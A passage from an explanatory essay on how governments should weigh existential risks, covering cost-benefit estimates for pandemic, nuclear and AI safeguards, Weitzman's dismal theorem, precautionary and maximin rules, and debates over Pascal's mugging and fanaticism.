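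The parts of the bundle also differ greatly in how much they must reduce risk to be worthwhile. About $300 billion of the listed $320 billion is for biological threats, with at most $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. On the pessimistic figures, the biological part must cut the decade's risk by 0.046 pp. That is about 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics on Ord's estimate of 3% per century, though this somewhat overstates the difficulty because Ord's figure leaves out pandemics that kill billions but allow recovery. The AI part must cut risk by only 0.0015 pp, or about 0.15% of the AI risk on Ord's estimate. So the spending on AI could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk very slightly, provided that it did not make matters worse. The biological spending must achieve a larger reduction, but it would also help against ordinary outbreaks.

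### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley object to basing democratic policy on the best-known argument for longtermism, though they are not hostile to longtermism itself, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. They think the argument justifies policies too extreme for a democracy. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any cut in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that carried a very small risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents never met the rest of humanity and trained to rebuild civilisation. To fund all this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

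They also object when advocates such as Matheny compare a cost of a few dollars per future life-year with the tens of thousands that governments pay to give a living patient another year. A government that funded everything that added future life-years for less than it pays per year for patients would spend far more than most of its citizens could accept.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the safeguards that do most to prevent extinction are mostly also worth their cost to people now alive. Further spending would reduce the risk by less and less. In their invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network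 would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 points.

The example shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish enough for cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist policy. The second safeguard still halves the remaining risk, and somebody who thinks trillions of lives are at stake would want it at nearly any price. The "almost as much" claim rests on a judgement about which safeguards exist and how well they work.

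The policies differ most clearly on refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people now alive, so they have almost no value when measured by the VSL, even though they might determine whether humanity has a future. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

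Longtermists then have to persuade people to give more, and one survey suggests that they could. When researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50%. It reached 77% when the researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

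Ord thinks the charge of overshooting assumes too narrow a view of why people care about humanity's survival. Someone may feel an obligation to the 10,000 generations who came before and not want their own to be the last. Even people who count future lives equally can think there are limits to what a government may demand. Similarly, most people who think foreigners matter as much as their compatriots do not conclude that their government should impoverish its own citizens to help foreigners.

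Ord's proposals are moderate. The world spends less than 0.001% of its income on existential risks, and he would raise that at least 100-fold, perhaps eventually to 1% of income. The $400 billion bundle would cost about 0.14% of American GDP a year, close to the lower of these targets.

Thornley accepts that other longtermist arguments do not lead to excessive spending, but replies that a government cannot use them to decide how much to spend. A finance ministry needs to know how much risk a safeguard must remove for each billion dollars, and it cannot get that number from a sense of duty to one's ancestors. It can get the number from cost-benefit analysis, but can apply it only if somebody can estimate how much risk the safeguard removes.

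### How much to spend against AI

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, arrives at sums far larger than the $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's bundle. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls sometime in the next twenty years, people should be willing to give up about 5% of GDP every year to eliminate it. They gave up about 4% during COVID, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

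That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much they should actually spend, Jones imagines a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

Here u is the wellbeing that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the person's remaining life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The calculation is selfish, since V leaves out children and everybody else. Jones assumes that

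δ(x) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−ax)].

The starting risk, δ₀, is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and Jones sets φ at one half. The constant a measures how effective spending is, and Jones sets it so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as their own, the optimum rises to 29.5%. Because the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. Counting only the interests of people now alive, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce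 it.

These shares are too high for the value of life used to calculate them. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 to each person, but 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years comes to about $134,000. The shares are too high because Jones's March 2025 version counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but subtracts only one year of it from consumption. With all ten years subtracted, the first dollar spent brings a benefit worth only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero.

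For a ten-year period, the correction changes the optimum as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The optimum of 15.8% therefore applies to a risk of 10% per decade, and a risk of 5% per decade gives about 8%. Selfish grounds can still justify large spending, but only for people who think the danger is several times Jones's baseline.

The other unknown is how much risk the spending would remove. Jones assumes in effect that Americans would have to spend about $44 trillion to reduce AI risk by a third of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley think that $400 billion would reduce the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by at least 0.1 percentage points, which makes each point of reduction more than thirty times cheaper. Neither assumption is based on measurement. If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments should certainly spend some money on safety, but they would run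 out of useful things to buy long before spending reached 15.8% of GDP.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises this difficulty too in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. During COVID, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they hoped to avoid, but it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most of the proposed measures would also change how companies develop AI, so they may slow progress as well as require spending. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual, which any calculation based on the VSL has to assume.

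### When a society should turn the technology down

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask when a society would do better without it. They compare two futures. In one, people remain in charge, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. In the other, AI takes over all economic decisions. It kills everyone at once with probability p, and otherwise the economy grows much faster, by perhaps 30% a year. If W₀ is the total discounted wellbeing in the slow future and W₁ is the total in the fast one when it goes well, a planner should accept the gamble only if (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

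p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use the standard formula u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), in which a higher θ means that each further gain matters less. If θ is greater than 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. They also work out how soon extinction could come if it were certain and the fast growth before it had to make up for it. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the results are:

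| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Most studies of how people behave suggest that θ is above 1, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that a society should accept only very small risks. They add that the people who will decide, such as the heads of AI companies, may be much more willing to gamble than everyone else. (Their text once misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but their table correctly gives 0.0028.)

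The low thresholds also depend on how far above subsistence people today are assumed to live. C measures consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level at which life has no value in the model, and the published thresholds imply that C is about 47,000 today. At θ = 1.5, people then already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that consumption could ever bring, so faster growth can add almost nothing. If C were only 50, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at about 9% instead of 0.28%.

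AI might offer the living longer lives as well as faster growth. Jones reports an earlier finding that people could reasonably accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI also reduced mortality. Someone who expects to die within thirty years has a selfish reason to hurry the development of a technology that might prevent this, even at some risk to everyone. A person who cares mainly about the distant future has much less reason to hurry, because a delay of a few decades matters little compared with extinction. The interests of people now alive can therefore be a reason both to spend on safety and to oppose a halt to AI development.

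### Why governments spend so little

If Shulman and Thornley are right, self-interested voters should already want more protection than they have. Leigh explains in his Australian Treasury lecture that governments do not provide it because other countries benefit from a safeguard without sharing its cost, so each government can hope that another will pay. By the American calculation, a country with a tenth of the population of the United States and the same VSL would gain about $65 billion from a safeguard that costs $400 billion. It would not buy the safeguard alone, even though the world would gain many times the cost.

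Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. This is a reason to think spending is too low only if their interests count, so it belongs with the first view more than the second. Leigh's other reasons apply even if only the living matter. A company that builds a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of making it safe go largely to other people, including its rivals. Voters have little reason to study remote dangers, since one vote hardly affects those dangers. Politicians get less credit for preventing a crisis than for managing one in public.

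Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that taking the danger of extinction seriously could weaken governments' response to it, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future. Suppose that each year a person has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a chance M of extinction. A purely selfish person then gives next year's wellbeing a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m) compared with this year's. Parents who care about their descendants as much as themselves can largely ignore m, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. If the population is stable, the weight becomes 1 − M. Extinction would kill their descendants too, so a higher M makes everyone more impatient, however much they care about their families.

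The effect is small unless the risk is very high. If people came to believe that extinction had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, they would value a benefit ten years away about 2% less. The 7% discount rate in the American calculation already halves the value of such a benefit. At a 3% annual chance of extinction, they would value it about 26% less, but there would also be much more risk for a safeguard to remove. The argument is also theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner do not test whether people who fear extinction save or invest less.

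They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular safeguard will work. These people can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, so they have no reason to become more impatient. Frightening the public about extinction may therefore achieve little unless someone also shows that the proposed safeguard would reduce the risk.

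## Third view: ruin should be avoided whatever its odds

The first two views multiply the probability of extinction by the loss it would bring. Some economists, lawyers and mathematicians think this method fails when a loss is total and permanent. They want such cases to have a separate rule that people can follow without knowing the odds.

### When expected loss has no limit

Weitzman (2009) gave the best-known mathematical argument for such a rule, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem covers cases in which worse disasters are rarer, but not rare enough to make up for how much worse they are. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results then gives an infinite total.

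A simple series shows the mechanism. Suppose that disasters come in grades, and each grade is half as likely as the one below it. If each grade is 1.5 times as bad as the last, the expected loss is

½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1.5² + ⅛ × 1.5³ + … = 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + … = 3.

If each grade is three times as bad as the last, the terms grow instead of shrinking, and the sum has no limit:

½ × 3 + ¼ × 3² + ⅛ × 3³ + … = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.38 + …

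| Worst grade counted | Its probability | Expected loss so far, if each grade is 1.5 times as bad | If each grade is 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 3% | 2.3 | 20 |
| 10th | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 170 |
| 20th | 1 in a million | 3.0 | 10,000 |
| 30th | 1 in a billion | 3.0 | 575,000 |

An analyst can ignore everything rarer than one in a million and still get almost exactly the right answer if each grade is 1.5 times as bad as the one before. But if each is three times as bad, the answer depends entirely on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

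Weitzman argues that real catastrophes may be like this because people have so little experience of them. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve. If people know how widely outcomes vary, the chance of one that is five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the variation from ten past observations, the true variation may be larger than it looks, and the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700. More observations narrow this gap, but a large gap always remains for disasters that are extreme enough. In the model, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size while the harm grows exponentially, so the harm eventually outruns the probability. (Strictly, what grows without limit is the amount people would give up today to guarantee themselves one more unit of consumption in the future.)

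Assuming that losses have a limit removes the infinity, and Weitzman makes this assumption too. His model sets a minimum level of consumption, which represents the end of civilisation, and derives it from λ, the value of survival as a multiple of consumption per person. λ plays the same role as the VSL in the second view. With Weitzman's figure for risk aversion, the equations imply that people should give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe.

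| Value of survival, λ | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% of consumption | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Studies of what people pay for their own safety put λ at about 100. Civilisation is presumably worth much more than that, but nobody knows how much more, so the infinity becomes a very large number that depends on a guess. Once λ is fixed, the odds matter a great deal. The theorem therefore gives us good reason to distrust a calculation that leaves out the worst outcomes, but much less reason to ignore probabilities.

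### What the theorem assumes

The economist Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000. The other is that the distribution has a very fat tail, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls very slowly. A moderately fat tail isn't enough, just as the series above still had a finite total when the probabilities halved and the losses grew slowly.

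Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to find out how fat the tail is. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of country-years. Larger falls were rarer, by enough to keep the expected loss finite unless people are more averse to risk than studies normally find. This is limited evidence about extinction, because every country in the data had survivors and a functioning world around it.

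The theorem also does not include policies. Nordhaus points out that if no safeguard could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect which safeguard a government buys, however much they add to the expected loss. In the terms of the four premises, the theorem is about p × L, but the decision depends on d × L. Extinction also sets an upper limit on L. If only people now alive count, the worst a disaster can do is kill all of them. Counting future people raises the limit but does not remove it, since humanity will die out eventually anyway.

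Part of the argument still holds. Weitzman (2011) was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics, and Nordhaus accepts that extreme outcomes sometimes determine the best policy. Analysts therefore cannot round a small probability down to zero just because it is hard to measure. Measurement is least difficult for natural asteroid impacts, whose probability Weitzman thought could be estimated fairly well from orbits and past collisions. Nobody has comparable records for engineered pandemics or misaligned AI, so estimates of those dangers depend much more on assumptions about the worst cases.

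### Choosing the least bad worst case

Economists speak of deep, or Knightian, uncertainty when nobody can give well-founded probabilities. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science has no agreed method for handling possible catastrophes under such uncertainty. One candidate is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

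The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice. The philosopher John Rawls had set out three conditions that make maximin reasonable:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
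2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which brings a rough judgement of probability back in.

Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, since anybody else would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the odds, which they do not under deep uncertainty. The second condition is a bigger obstacle to maximin, because people usually care a great deal about what they would give up. Eliminating the worst case for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, and eliminating it for pandemics might mean keeping everybody at home indefinitely.

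Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should probably allow it. The case for maximin is far stronger when the possible loss is extinction, though regulators still need to know what people would lose by taking the precaution.

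Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because many experts expect a substantial risk of catastrophe but none can measure it precisely. But Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk roughly, by multiplying the chances that AI becomes extremely capable, that it is misaligned and that it then destroys humanity. If so, regulators could use those estimates in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and would not need maximin. Tokson's proposal is also much milder than maximin. It supports laws like California's proposed SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models but would not have ruled out the worst case.

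### How small risks add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They use "ruin" for a loss that cannot be recovered from, like that of a gambler who loses everything and can no longer play. They point out that anyone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined.

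Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

This is a strong reply to people who judge each risk on its own. If some benefit justifies a 0.1% risk this year, a similar benefit will justify it next year, and a thousand such decisions will probably end in extinction.

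The same table shows why the odds still matter. At a constant yearly risk of h, humanity survives for 1/h years on average, so cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds about 9,000 years. Ruin is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total is 0.2, and humanity has about an 82% chance of never dying out from that cause. The argument therefore supports lowering the risk and keeping it low, as believers in a "time of perils" also want.

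Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. Crossing the road may kill a pedestrian but cannot end humanity, so the rule does not forbid it. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably. Weitzman also worried about fat tails, but he thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature. He and Taleb's group disagree about whether the threat is realistic, and a rule that ignores probability cannot settle that disagreement.

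### When every option could end in ruin

The standard objection to precaution is that inaction has risks too. Sunstein argued in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Sunstein (2003) says people miss this because of "system neglect", in which they focus on the danger they want to regulate and overlook the dangers that regulation creates.

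Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, gives a case in which both choices could be catastrophic. Governments could cool the Earth by injecting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Global warming might otherwise make much of the world's land too hot and humid at times for people to survive outdoors. But a war or pandemic might stop the injections, and the particles would disappear within about ten years. Temperatures would then shoot up while people were still struggling with the first disaster, which Baum thinks could cause extinction. A rule against risking catastrophe would prohibit both injecting the particles and not injecting them. Similar conflicts arise over asteroid deflection, which could also be used as a weapon, and over halting AI that might have prevented other disasters.

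The rule works better when one option carries no risk of catastrophe. For instance, it would have forbidden the 1945 atomic bomb test, because cancelling the test carried no risk of killing everyone.

Ranking safeguards is a harder problem for this view. Suppose one safeguard would cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, and another at the same price would cut it only to 0.99%. Extinction is still the worst case with either safeguard or with neither, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of the three options. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, which leads to the same tie, since 1% of infinity and 0.1% of infinity are both infinite. Even complete protection against engineered pandemics would not break the tie as long as AI or an asteroid could still kill everyone. Choosing the safeguard that makes extinction least likely would break it, but that requires probabilities.

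One reply is to use maximin only under deep uncertainty. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can often give a range, and a range may be enough. On the pessimistic figures in the second view, the $400 billion bundle pays for itself if it cuts the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.062 percentage points. If experts agree only that the cut lies between 0.1 and 0.5 points, the government can buy the bundle without knowing more. It needs another rule only if the range includes values on both sides of 0.062. This restriction prevents governments from applying maximin to well-understood risks, but it doesn't help them choose between two safeguards whose effects are both unknown.

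Another reply is to limit the rule to cheap safeguards. This fits Rawls's second condition, but Sunstein notes that it may make the rule trivial, since everybody would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. The rule is less trivial if governments neglect even cheap protection. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) bases a principle of this kind partly on deep uncertainty, and partly on politicians' tendency to delay and people's failure to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The last reason supports calculating expected value correctly. The cost of a safeguard must also include lost benefits, because a ban that costs the government almost nothing may deprive people of a valuable technology.

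### Who has to prove that something is safe

On the first two views, people who want a safeguard have to show that it would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. Taleb and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity. A laboratory wanting to make a pathogen more contagious, or a company wanting to train a more powerful AI system, would have to show with near-certainty that the work could not cause ruin, even if its benefits would be large. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, by contrast, the planner accepts a 0.28% chance of extinction in return for faster growth.

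Taleb and colleagues would rather remove the source of a danger, or build barriers that stop harm from spreading, than add a new system to counter it, because the new system may create further risks. They would have more reason to restrict dangerous pathogen research than to develop elaborate countermeasures against what it produces. Their argument therefore supports stopping some activities more clearly than it supports standing safeguards, unless the safeguard is itself a barrier, such as secure laboratory containment.

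## Fourth view: tiny probabilities should not steer policy

People who hold the third view would guard against ruin whatever its odds. Other critics of expected-extinction reasoning think nearly the opposite, that some probabilities are too low to act on, no matter how much is at stake. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment about a mugger.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this notation 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. You would give the threat a tiny probability, but the stranger can name a bigger number by adding a few symbols, and your probability will not shrink nearly as fast as the number grows. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of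 rationality than pay, but he could not say what was wrong with the calculation that favours paying.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the story into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) chance that the mugger can work magic and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days and give up one, so he hands over the wallet. Unlike the original wager, the deal involves no infinite reward, so Pascal can't reject it by objecting to infinities.

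In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the stake is human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The only company able to make a vaccine also brews beer, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance if it is. That makes one in a quadrillion (10^−15). Multiplied by Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, it comes to ten lives saved in expectation, for £2. If humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the pint is still worth a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (The dialogue has 200 days, which is a slip.)

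One objection is that other stories point the other way, such as one in which refusing the pint saves humanity, so they all cancel out. Balfour's mugger replies that the stories would have to balance exactly. Suppose you are choosing between two grocery shops. On the way to one, you might crash into an envoy about to sign a peace treaty. The other's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. Both stories are far-fetched, but they are unlikely to be equally probable, and the slightest difference in probability, multiplied by 10^16 lives, matters more than the price of the groceries.

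Both Pascals are trapped because they accept a view called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain good. Anyone who multiplies probability by value and sets no limit on value is a fanatic. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also gives a version for disasters, which is closer to the case of extinction. In this version, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

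This is a particular problem for the first view. On Bostrom's larger estimate of 10^52 future lives, it implies that a government should let a million citizens die of a curable disease if that would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^45. Hardly anyone believes this, and a critic can fairly ask why we should trust the same arithmetic when the numbers are less extreme.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

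Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999.

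| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Every swap looks like a bargain, yet anybody who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of these features:

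- **Recklessness:** any sure good, however large, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some greater good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If you are not timid, you will always accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for some larger prize. A finite number of these trades can take you from a ticket that is certain to win to one with any probability above zero. If your preferences are also transitive, you must prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes you reckless.

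Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay the devil to get the first ticket back and then start swapping again. Most people are therefore left to choose between recklessness and timidity.

A timid person has to turn down one of the devil's swaps, and that refusal is harder to defend than it sounds. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person would not exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. The raffle can be improved in small steps. In the first, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives the other time, which is surely better than saving 1,000 every time. In the second, it saves 100,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 998 the other time. After 1,000 steps like these, a winning ticket saves nobody one time in 100,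 so the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Each step is an obvious improvement, but the timid person has to deny that the final raffle is better than the original.

Timidity doesn't rule out long shots either. The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that extra lives or years eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose past, according to its historians, was as happy as its present. If the historians are right, the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If a far-fetched conspiracy theory is right and the past was horrible, helping even a few people adds much more. A timid government might therefore pass up a policy that helps everyone if the historians are right, and choose one that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

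Recklessness also has problems. Take a gamble that yields 2 units of value with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would give back any amount they won to play again. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible results, which makes little sense. Reckless people must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite good to any finite good. This is a problem for anyone who reaches the first view by recklessness, because even a billion more years of human life is finite. Such a person should abandon asteroid defence and vaccines for any project with a better chance of an infinite reward.

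### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks timidity has worse consequences. He begins with a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. One will certainly save a life from malaria by providing bednets. The other studies whether "positronium", a form of matter that will be common in the far future, could run computations that sustain infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that the $2,000 makes the difference might be 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bednets, but he does not trust it, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

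These experiments give a reason to distrust the habit of rounding 1% down to zero. They provide little evidence about how to treat 1 in 10^100, because nobody has a track record with probabilities that small. Wilkinson's case depends more on two arguments about consistency.

One objection concerns scale. Suppose you think a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Is it ever better than saving one person for certain? If you say yes, for some number of lives N, then multiplying both sides by 1,000 gives a choice between a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1,000N people and saving 1,000 people for certain. Your preference has to change, although the two choices have the same structure. If you say no, then the one-in-a-billion chance is never better than even the most trivial sure benefit. In that case, there must be two probabilities,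 as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than the smallest benefit at the higher one.

The other argument is that if value has an upper limit, the right choice today can depend on how well things went in ancient Egypt. Suppose a world with x million good lives has value x/(x + 100), which can never exceed 1. You can either add 1 million good lives for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 1 billion.

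| Good lives in the ancient world | Value added by the sure million | Value added by the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |
| 1 billion | 0.00008 | 0.00043 |

The sure million is the better choice if no one lived in the past, but the gamble is about five times better if a billion people lived well in antiquity. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a government might need to consult Egyptologists before deciding how much risk to take.

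This argument relies on the principle that, roughly, things we cannot affect should not alter our choices. Russell replies that the general principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version still supports fanaticism. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument against this objection. The dispute is unresolved, and every position has some consequence that its own defenders find strange.

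### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this idea in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Monton's main reason is that you only live once. A gambler who faces the same bet millions of times can expect the wins to make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

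Wilkinson replies that this might justify caution about your own life, but the fate of the world depends on the choices of countless people, whose bets can average out. His reply is weaker than it looks for extinction, because everyone who works to prevent it is betting on the survival of the same species. If a thousand people each bet on a separate coin toss, about 500 will win, but if they all bet on heads in a single toss, they will win or lose together.

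The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives three proposals for where to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because a man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the day and did not worry about it. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. Monton's figure is 1 in 2 quadrillion. The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion and lead to very different advice.

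| Possibility | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger in the alley delivers | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| The £2 pint saves humanity | 1 in 1 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| A natural asteroid ends humanity this century | 1 in 150 million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| A 1-in-a-million yearly risk, over one year | 1 in 1 million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
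| The same risk, over ten years | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| The same risk, over two centuries | 1 in 5,000 | Count | Count | Count |
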